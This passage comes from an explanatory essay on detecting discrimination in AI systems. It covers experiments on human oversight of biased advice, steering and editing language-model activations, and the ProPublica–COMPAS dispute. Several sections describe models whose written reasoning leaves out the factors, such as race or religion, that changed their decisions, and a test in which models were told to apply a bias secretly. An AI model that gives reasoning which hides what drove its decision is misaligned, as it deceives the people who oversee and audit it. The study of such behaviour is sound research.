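In a simulation run before the study, Daish and colleagues found that the unequal numbers had no significant effect. But the observed gaps are close to what chance would produce, so the experiment is weak evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. Participants understood the charts fairly well, correctly identifying the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

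People can also understand a measured difference and still disagree about whether it is unfair. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, gave 85 people figures on how accurately a hypothetical system detected cancer in two racial groups. They recruited through a computer science department, graduate residences and data science groups, so many participants probably had more technical knowledge than the usual online volunteers.

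Participants preferred a system with equal accuracy for both groups when they had no information about how well models trained separately on each group performed, or when they learned that those models performed equally well. When the separate models performed unequally, participants often thought it fairer for the final system to keep the difference. They were less willing to accept a difference they blamed on unbalanced data collection. As in the experiment on reoffending, people's prior beliefs affected whether they saw the information as evidence of unfairness.

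### Professionals

In the largest experiment with professionals, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. The staff followed advice from a discriminatory AI as often as advice from a fair one, so their experience offered little protection against biased advice. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

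Changing the model achieved more than relying on the professionals to correct it, since the fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions. It did not reduce nationality bias, and the professionals' own prejudices still influenced their decisions. The study mainly compared fair with discriminatory advice, so its result is better evidence about professional judgement than about explanations.

People outside these professions also follow biased advice. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a race-biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

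Some evidence on whether explanations help professionals comes from medicine, though it concerns accuracy and not discrimination. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Adding a heat map of the pixels behind the prediction raised it to 88.5%, a further increase that was not statistically significant.

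### Would trained auditors do better?

In most of these experiments, lay people did short, unfamiliar tasks. Participants in the biography experiment usually finished in 10 to 13 minutes, and those in the experiment on reoffending took about 18. Their decisions did not affect real loan applicants or prisoners, so they had less reason to think hard than a bank or a parole board would. Newer work on explanations has similar limits. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), which studies biased AI advice with and without explanations, also uses simulated hiring decisions.

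Field studies examine decisions with higher stakes, but their results are harder to interpret. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studies recruiters at the company Jobindex, who fill real jobs from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, they have been able to consult an AI's list of recommended candidates before searching for themselves. The recruiters decide for each job whether to use the list, often based on the job's industry and how difficult the job seems. Differences between jobs filled with and without the AI could therefore be due to the jobs rather than the AI.

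A supporter of transparency can reply that auditors would have training and time, and would know that they were looking for discrimination. Their task would also differ from that of participants in the loan experiment, who made one decision at a time and, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge, never saw the whole pool of applicants. An auditor could examine thousands of applications together and change one feature at a time to see how that affected the model's output.

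Some evidence supports this reply. The graduate students who judged the wolf and husky classifier had studied machine learning, and nearly all mentioned the snow once they saw explanations. In the loan experiment, even lay people with a few minutes' instruction made better use of explanations once they knew about the bias.

But training and warnings have not worked reliably. Many participants in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed experiment had trained a model before, yet a warning led people to reject the defective model with only one explanation method. The banking and personnel staff in Italy and Germany knew their fields but followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice.

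What an auditor is told would also matter. In the loan experiment, the useful information was the model's acceptance rates for men and women and a list of the colleges that women tended to attend, neither of which comes from the model's weights. The explanations then helped participants see which applicants the bias had affected. Some participants changed "late" predictions for women from women's colleges because, they said, the model had given the college unfair weight.

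This suggests that auditors might use a model's logic more effectively after a comparison of groups has shown them a problem. None of these experiments tested this directly. A direct test would give trained auditors a model with a hidden proxy, show some only its weights and others only its results by group, and count how many found the proxy and repaired the model.

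## Experiments on the internals of language models

An auditor can look up how much a ZIP code counts in the small loan model, but a language model that screens résumés has billions of weights, none of which belongs to a single named input. Researchers have looked for bias in such models by comparing the outputs for matched applicants, reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer), and measuring or altering the numbers inside the model as it works.

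### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, and each layer adjusts a token's list using the lists of the tokens before it. Researchers call these numbers activations. The model's weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with the input. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's activations into a probability for each possible next token, such as "Yes" or "No".

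Real models use thousands of numbers per token, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose that at one layer, résumés with names common among white Americans have average activations of (6, 2), and the same résumés with names common among Black Americans average (2, 5). The difference between the averages, (4, −3), points from one group towards the other, so it serves as a direction for race. Dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.8, −0.6).

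An examiner can calculate any résumé's position along this direction. A résumé with activations (7, 4), for example, is at 0.8 × 7 − 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. The average position is 3.6 for résumés with white names and −1.4 for those with Black names.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, describe three ways to use a direction:

- Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations. Adding (4, −3) once moves a résumé from the average for Black names to the average for white names.
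- Erasure moves every résumé to position zero.
- Affine editing moves every résumé to some other chosen position, such as the midpoint between the two groups, which here is 1.1.

If steering along a direction changes the model's answer, that direction can affect the decision, which a correlation alone would not establish. But strong enough steering moves the activations far from any that real text produces.

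### Sparse autoencoders

To find a direction for race, someone has to decide to look for race. A sparse autoencoder searches for concepts without labels. Goodfire's *Understanding and steering Llama 3* describes it as essentially a two-layer network with a penalty that keeps most of its hidden units inactive. Researchers use it like this:

1. Run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations at one layer.
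2. Train the autoencoder to convert each list of activations into a much longer list that is mostly zeros, and then back into the original with as little error as possible.
3. For each entry in the longer list, collect the passages that raise it most, and describe what they have in common.
4. Raise one entry or set it to zero, convert the list back, and let the language model continue. Any change in the answer is an effect of that entry.

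Many researchers call these entries features. "Latents", the other common name, avoids confusion with a model's inputs.

The descriptions depend on the text used in the third step. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, found a latent with the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". In hospital notes, it responded to heart valve replacements, so an auditor who searched only the labels would have missed it.

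### What the written reasoning leaves out

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated test that needs only a model's answers and its chain of thought, with no access to its internals. They gave seven models three tasks: screening 1,336 résumés, deciding 2,500 invented loan applications and deciding 1,500 invented university applications. The test has five steps:

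1. A second language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests attributes that might affect a decision.
2. For each attribute, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that makes the attribute prominent and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. The researchers count the pairs with different decisions. If the attribute had no influence, the changes would go each way about equally often.
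5. Another language model checks whether the reasoning in those pairs gave the attribute as a reason. The researchers drop any attribute that more than 30% of the responses cited.

An "unverbalized" bias in this study is therefore one that the reasoning mostly leaves out, not always one it never mentions.

In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, typically by 3 to 5 percentage points. One model, QwQ-32B, also preferred candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not ask for any language. In lending, two models favoured applications written in a formal tone and three favoured applicants with good English. Across the three tasks, every gender effect that the models did not mention favoured women, and every such effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group.

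Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants with a minority religion. In one pair, the applications differed only in a sentence about religion and had the same debt-to-income ratio. The reasoning for the refusal treated that ratio as decisive, while the reasoning for the approval treated it as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Read alone, either explanation would have looked like an ordinary financial argument. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed gave religion as a reason.

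Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps were little use to people who did not know what to look for. The test partly solves this problem because a language model lists possible influences to check, including some, such as formal writing, that earlier audits of these tasks had not covered. The test still can't find an influence that is not on the list. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply a bias secretly, the test caught 34 of 40 cases.

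A mention in the reasoning is little better than silence as evidence of fairness. One race-related attribute came up in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. In loan decisions, Grok's responses sometimes included the applicant's background but dismissed it as irrelevant. The test counts a dismissal as a mention and drops the attribute, so a model could pass even if race still affected its decisions.

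Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, and they treat each shift as something to investigate, not as a finding of discrimination. For example, a lender might defend a preference for good English in loan applications, but that preference could also put applicants of some national origins at a disadvantage. The rewritten applications may also differ in more than the intended attribute. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes for reasons of this kind, but some faulty ones may have got through.

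Asking a model to reason before it answers does not reliably make it fairer. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions about gender that could not be answered from the text provided. With written reasoning, Llama-8B correctly answered that the information was missing 76% of the time on one set of questions, up from 43%. On another set, QwQ's rate of correct answers fell from 85% to 68%.

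Pearman and colleagues also trained small networks to predict from a model's activations whether it would give a stereotyped answer. The predictions were usually accurate whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers concluded that gender bias remained inside the models. This accuracy is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because the activations of any model, biased or not, have to carry information about its coming answer.

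Reading the chain of thought may also become less useful as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He gives this as a reason to develop methods that inspect activations directly.

### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

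Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed race and gender gaps from language models' hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks repeated such tests with real résumés, changing only the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and got the same result. They then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, and in some tests by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

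The gaps came back even though every prompt still contained an instruction against bias. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points when the researchers added details about Meta. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they removed it from the prompts.

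Under the European directive's definition, refusing a white candidate an interview because of race is direct discrimination, just as it would be for a Black candidate. A 12-point gap in interview rates could pass or fail the four-fifths rule, depending on the overall rate. Rates of 62% and 50% have a ratio of 0.81 and pass, while rates of 32% and 20% have a ratio of 0.63 and fail.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's chain of thought never mentioned either. For three other models, they searched the reasoning for key words and had GPT-4o review it, and again found no sign of bias.

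Asking for written reasoning removed the racial gap in the tests with Meta's details, but the gap returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10%. An employer who tested only one version of the prompt could therefore have approved a system that discriminated under another.

Karvonen and Marks then changed the models' activations. They built directions for race and gender from a separate set of short, invented scenarios, so the résumés played no part in choosing them. At each layer, they took the difference between two groups' average activations and divided each number in it by how much that number usually varies. They scaled the result to a length of 1 and found the midpoint between the groups. While the model read a résumé, they applied this formula to every token at every layer:

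new activations = old activations − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

In the two-number example, without the adjustment for variation, the résumé at (7, 4) has a position of 3.2, which is 2.1 above the midpoint. Subtracting 2.1 × (0.8, −0.6) gives (5.32, 5.26). Suppose the same résumé with a Black-sounding name has activations of (3, 7). Its position is −1.8, which is 2.9 below the midpoint, and subtracting −2.9 × (0.8, −0.6) also gives (5.32, 5.26). The two versions now have the same activations, so the rest of the model has to treat them alike. In a real model, a name changes the activations in other ways too, so some of the gap can remain.

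The edit narrowed the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually to less than 1. It also somewhat reduced the models' general ability, which Karvonen and Marks measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| Model | Points lost on MMLU | Score with the edit | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.7 | 69.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.1 | 76.2% | 77.3% |
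| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 75.2% | 75.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.8% | 79.9% |

The choice of edit mattered. Erasing the directions, instead of moving activations to the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

In another test, the researchers removed the names and used alumni group membership as a proxy for race, listing either a historically Black university, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown or Emory. Even without names, the models favoured candidates from the historically Black universities. The edit, using directions built from explicit signs of race, reduced this gap too, which suggests that the models were inferring race from the university.

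This is the strongest evidence so far that access to a model's internals can help correct discrimination. However, Karvonen and Marks found the gaps by comparing outputs, not by examining the internals. To correct them, they needed examples labelled by race and gender and the ability to alter activations, but they did not need to understand how the models judged a résumé. All four models they edited had public weights. An employer that uses a closed model through its provider's website cannot alter the model's activations.

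Moving every candidate to the same point on a race direction is also a form of race-blindness, so the edited model has less information to correct for bias in reference letters.

### A race latent in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace examined the internals of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each. They ran hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race, through each model and recorded the highest value of each latent in each note. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from these values whether the patient was Black or white.

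In both models, the latent that best predicted race responded to references to African American identity. Used alone, it scored 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the smaller model it also responded to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration, and the larger model showed similar associations. A paired test of outputs could have shown that race changed an answer, but it would not have revealed these associations.

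To see whether the latent affected decisions, the researchers raised it while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising latents for white identity changed that share by −1 and 9 points. None of the written reasoning gave race as a factor, and in one example the steered model cited stress and medication.

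These increases do not measure how differently the models would treat real Black and white patients. The latent also responds to violence and drug use, so raising it may increase the predicted risk through those associations even if the patient's race stays the same. The experiment does show that this mixture of concepts can affect the model's judgement about the patient.

Ahsan and Wallace then tried to remove the bias. In a simple task, the models invented a patient with a given condition, and the researchers counted how many were Black. They compared the effect of setting the latent to zero with that of instructing the models to avoid stereotypes.

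| Condition | Model | Share Black, no change | With instruction | With latent at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Setting the latent to zero had much less effect in realistic tasks. The models read a patient's notes and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions, or whether a patient in pain should get medication. Each case came in two versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. The researchers set seven or nine race-related latents to zero, but the preference for "Yes" over "No" changed by less than 3% in every task. The racial gap stayed the same in three of the five tests and shrank slightly in two. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four, though in the cocaine task it overcorrected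 and made the models more likely to answer "Yes" for white patients.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex cases, information about race is spread over many latents and mixed with clinical concepts. Removing all these latents could make the diagnosis less accurate. An auditor would also face the proxy problem again inside the model, and would have to decide whether a latent for, say, high blood pressure was standing in for race.

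Their results do not contradict those of Karvonen and Marks, because the methods and tasks differed. Karvonen and Marks moved activations along a direction at every layer, while the other team switched off a few latents, mostly at a single layer. Instructions that failed in the hiring tasks worked fairly well in the hospital tasks.

### Equal approvals and an internal difference

Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann of the Bank of England looked for bias inside Gemma-3-12B, a model whose decisions seemed fair. For their preliminary draft *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), they wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, loan size and location, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names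 and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, favouring the white-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10. The similar approval rates therefore did not result from many opposing biases cancelling out.

They then compared the activations for the last token of each application, which the model uses to produce its decision. The average difference between the two groups was close to zero at the first layer and grew until the second-to-last. Tripathy and Buckmann read this as the model amplifying a racial signal. But the activations also grew, and the difference was about 1% of their size both at layer 24, where the growth began, and near the end. The increase in the difference alone is therefore weak evidence that race became more important to the model.

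Steering gave stronger evidence. The researchers took 32 approved applications with white-associated names and pushed their activations towards the average for Black-associated names. At layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the average difference between the two groups turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Steering in the late layers had little effect. But when the researchers took the difference from a late layer and added ten times as much of it at layer 24, all 32 decisions changed. The late layers therefore still contained information that could affect a decision when added at an earlier layer.

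The effect was one-sided, in that shifting the model's representations of refused applicants with Black-associated names towards the average for white-associated names produced few approvals. In another model, Qwen2.5-14B, steering mainly changed decisions on applications with Black-associated names. In a third, Llama-3.1-8B, it made the output incoherent.

As a check, Tripathy and Buckmann built directions from pairs of names associated with the same race. These directions changed far fewer decisions, so the effect was not simply due to swapping one name for another. But the differences between same-race names were also much smaller, so multiplying them by the same number gives a weaker intervention. A stricter check would have used interventions of equal size.

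The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to search four layers for latents that differed between the paired applications, but the ones they found had no recognisable connection with race. They think the information about race may be spread over many latents, or that a larger autoencoder might be needed to find it. An auditor who relied on this tool alone would have wrongly reported that the model had no racial signal, even though steering could reverse its decisions.

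### Is an internal race signal discrimination?

Discrimination law concerns how people are treated, and the model in the mortgage test treated matched applicants almost identically. A human underwriter who notices that an applicant is probably Black but applies the same standard has not discriminated. Any model that reads names will have different activations for different names. Information about race can also have legitimate uses, and Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether developers should remove it.

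The steering was also far stronger than the effect of any applicant's name. If the natural difference is about 1% of the size of the activations, steering at 40 times that difference changes them by about 40%. Reversing a decision this way shows that race could affect the model's decisions under some condition, but not that the condition ever occurs.

A test of outputs covers only the prompts that someone tried. Gemma-3 and other models had gaps of less than 2 points in Karvonen and Marks's simple hiring test, but larger gaps once the prompt described a real company. A lender that changed its instructions might also see larger gaps. Tripathy and Buckmann argue that equal outputs are therefore not enough to show that a model is safe to use, and they propose that regulators also ask vendors for steering tests.

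Tschantz distinguishes a feature's capacity to act as a proxy from a model's actual use of it. The steering experiment is evidence that the feature has this capacity, and the paired applications are evidence that the model hardly used it in this test. On this evidence, the model did not directly discriminate by name in these 1,500 pairs. The test did not measure indirect discrimination, because the applications in each pair had the same income, credit score and county, and real groups differ in all three.

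An internal signal is still a good reason to test outputs under more varied conditions. Those tests would measure what applicants experience, whereas there is no agreed threshold at which a steering result should worry a lender. A regulator that refused every model with a detectable race signal might have to refuse nearly every model that processes names.

### Neurons that people can read

Burrell's third form of opacity was a mismatch between optimisation and human reasoning. She illustrated it with a digit recogniser whose hidden nodes did not match any stroke a person would name. For years, researchers found a similar mismatch in language models. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron, a single calculating unit like one of Burrell's nodes, was not a natural unit for human understanding, which was one reason for building sparse autoencoders. The leading theory of why neurons were hard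 to interpret was that networks have more concepts to represent than neurons, so they pack unrelated concepts into the same ones.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he counts these two halves separately. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and better-designed networks. He also argues that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things have expanded from one concept to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy",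 then "diy", and later "do it yourself".

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and he warns that the 90% depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job. Other studies offer some support:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders.
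- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons were enough to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, in a comparison with random text. They accept that some neurons do have unrelated jobs.
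- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

A neuron can have a simple effect even when the inputs it responds to seem unrelated. In one of Shone and Dunlap's examples, a neuron responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to a question about the author of a gospel. In both cases it adds "John", which is the gospel author's name and the first word of the tool's name, John the Ripper.

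Critics doubt how much this changes. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want to understand models partly to predict how they will behave in unfamiliar situations. Neurons that are easy to describe on known text may not help with that. The hiring experiments lend this objection some support, since a careers page was enough to bring back a racial gap.

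The neuron findings weaken Burrell's account of the third form of opacity in one respect, because units in modern language models often correspond to something people can name. In Facchini and Termine's terms, these models are less semantically opaque than researchers believed in 2023.

These experiments help much less with the opacity that comes from scale. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. A decision about a whole résumé probably depends on far more neurons. The auditor would then be like someone reading Burrell's spam filter, who understands each weight but not how the filter affects Nigerian senders. An auditor could know that a neuron represents Morehouse College and still not know whether the model treats the college's graduates fairly.

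Readable neurons might still help auditors investigate a gap they have already found. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in deliberately retrained models. Steering models with neurons also worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, although neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A direct test for discrimination would be to ask auditors to find the neurons responsible for the 11-point gap in the hiring prompts, then check whether switching them off closes the gap as well as Karvonen and Marks's edit did. The mortgage model would be a harder test, because sparse autoencoders did not reveal a racial signal there that steering had already exposed.

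## Deployed systems studied without their code

Karvonen and Marks could edit a model's activations because they had its weights. Investigators of a commercial product rarely have its weights, but they can sometimes get its scores and find out what later happened to the people it scored. They have done this with a score that American courts use for defendants and another that American hospitals use for patients.

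### ProPublica's count of errors

The company Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS, a set of scores for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Its questionnaire has 137 items, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. The software converts the answers into scores from 1 to 10. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 study of a New Mexico jail, lists pretrial, sentencing and jail management decisions among the uses of COMPAS.

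The news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS for racial bias in 2016. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that ProPublica chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office handed over the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, then used names and dates of birth to match them with court records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates.

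ProPublica compared errors among the 7,214 people it could follow for two years. It treated scores of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as "higher risk". A false positive is therefore someone rated higher risk who was not arrested again within those two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
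| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Rearrested | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share rearrested among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica compared defendants' risk ratings with their later arrests without seeing the formula behind the ratings. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Among people the police rearrested, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk rating.

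### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe's defence relied on the last row of the table. About 60% of the people rated higher risk went on to a new arrest, whether they were Black or white, so a judge could read the score the same way for both. The company said that unbiased scoring would produce unequal error rates if the groups' scores were distributed differently, and that those error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a paper by other researchers, supported the company and concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias.

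ProPublica answered that a score can look unbiased to a judge and biased to a defendant. The judge wants to know how many people labeled higher-risk will reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being wrongly labeled.

These two measures are easy to confuse. In the same reply, ProPublica described the 45% as the share of COMPAS's higher-risk ratings of Black defendants that were wrong. That share was 37% (805 of 2,174), compared with 41% for white defendants.

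### Why both standards cannot hold

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a score cannot generally meet both sides' fairness criteria when the groups' base rates differ. The base rate here is the share of a group that is arrested again.

Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and the police will rearrest 50 people in group A and 20 in group B. In each group, a score flags 60% of the people who will be rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested. Northpointe wanted this second rate to be equal across groups.

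| Group | Will be rearrested | Of these, flagged | Will not be rearrested | Of these, flagged | Rearrested among flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 60% | 40% |
| B | 20 | 12 | 80 | 8 | 60% | 10% |

The false positive rate is four times as high in group A. Wrongly flagging 32 people in group B instead of 8 would equalise the rates. But then only 12 of the 44 people flagged in that group, or 27%, would be rearrested, and a flag would no longer indicate the same chance of rearrest in both groups.

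Chouldechova's equation gives the general relationship:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (share of rearrested people whom the score flags)

If the share of flagged people who are rearrested is the same across groups but the overall rearrest rate is not, the groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates, except in special cases such as a score that never flags anyone wrongly. In the Broward data, the overall rearrest rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

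The proof explains the gap in error rates, but the gap can still do harm. Chouldechova shows that if a higher-risk rating brings a longer sentence, the gap in error rates becomes a gap in punishment. If judges gave 12 months to everyone rated higher risk and no time to anyone else, then among people who would not be rearrested, Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants.

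These measures cannot all be equal across the two groups, so Chouldechova compares the options. Lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to the white level while keeping v equal would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who are later rearrested. Letting v differ a little between the groups makes many more combinations of error rates possible. Setting a different threshold for each race is one way to do this, but it would be direct discrimination.

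Both sides also relied on arrests, which are not the same as crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from the other, both the base rates and the error rates are wrong.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building ProPublica's dataset had inflated the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, rearrested or not. It did affect the share of flagged people who were rearrested, the figure Northpointe used in its defence.

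### An attempt to reconstruct the formula

ProPublica also examined whether race made a difference between otherwise similar defendants. It used a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to adjust for age, sex, criminal history, the current charge and later arrests. It found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher-risk rating. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe had disclosed some of the formula's factors, such as education and employment, but not the calculations.

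Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out part of the formula from the same data. Northpointe's guide for practitioners described the violence score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three subscales, but gave no weights. In such a formula, each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. The researchers plotted scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal record before their current arrest. If the guide was right, these scores would lie on a straight line.

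For the general reoffending score, Rudin and colleagues estimated that the raw score fell with age by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.033 a year from then until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

The curve matters for race because ProPublica's regression grouped people into three broad age bands. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages fall in the 25 to 45 band, but the raw scores for those ages differ by about 0.34 on the estimated curve. When a regression treats the two ages as the same, this difference can appear as an effect of race.

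Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age effect from each COMPAS score and tried to predict the remainder. Adding race to the criminal history data barely improved the predictions. With their most accurate method, the typical error fell from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depended at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

They acknowledge that this conclusion is tentative, because only Northpointe could verify it. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items used in the subscales for education, work and substance abuse. Criminal history also explained surprisingly little of the scores, so answers about work and money may matter more. One item is about how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage, and the answer could be a proxy for race.

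The researchers also tested a rule that anyone can read, which predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. In their abstract, Rudin and colleagues call this rule as "unfair" as COMPAS, but the gap for COMPAS was about 21 points. They make a better comparison with a simple model from earlier work, which uses age and the number of prior offences and has a gap as large as that of COMPAS. Anyone reading that model could see where its gap came from, but would still have to decide whether courts should use age and past arrests in this way.

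### What publishing the formula would settle

Rudin and colleagues consider the secrecy of COMPAS a larger problem than its unequal error rates. They argue that people will keep disagreeing about how to define fairness, but courts could have transparency now because simple models predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS.

Rudin and colleagues' best evidence concerns mistakes in individual cases. A prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez noticed an error on his COMPAS form after a parole board turned him down. He could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. Rudin and colleagues also found people with long criminal records and very low scores, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had the lowest possible score for violence. They suspect that someone entered the wrong data, but they could not check.

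Northpointe replied that its guide had described the formula only informally, and that every agency using COMPAS had full access to its scoring logic. Rudin and colleagues quote this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) and point out that the agency's access does not help the person being scored. In Wisconsin, a pre-sentence report that uses COMPAS must warn that the company has withheld how it weighs the factors. Criminal Legal News' *Biased Algorithms Are Still a Problem* reports that Northpointe asked a federal court in New York to keep its materials from an expert working for people denied parole. By 2020, though, Rudin and colleagues understood that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent.

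With the formula, outsiders could determine how the score uses age, whether Rodríguez's error changed his result, and how many questions count. Equivant said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items play no part in the risk score, and Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the violence score uses at most 26. If outsiders also had the defendants' answers, they could calculate how much the questions about work and education contribute to the racial gap.

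The COMPAS formula would not show which standard of fairness a court should adopt. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about that while working from largely the same counts. The formula also would not show whether the police arrest Black and white offenders at the same rate. Because the formula was secret, people argued about facts that Northpointe could have supplied quickly, but disclosing it probably would not have ended the central dispute.

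Rudin and colleagues say they found the flaw in ProPublica's regression only because ProPublica had released its data and code. The dataset has since become a standard test for fairness methods. Bao, Zhou and colleagues criticise this practice in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021).

### A health score that predicted cost

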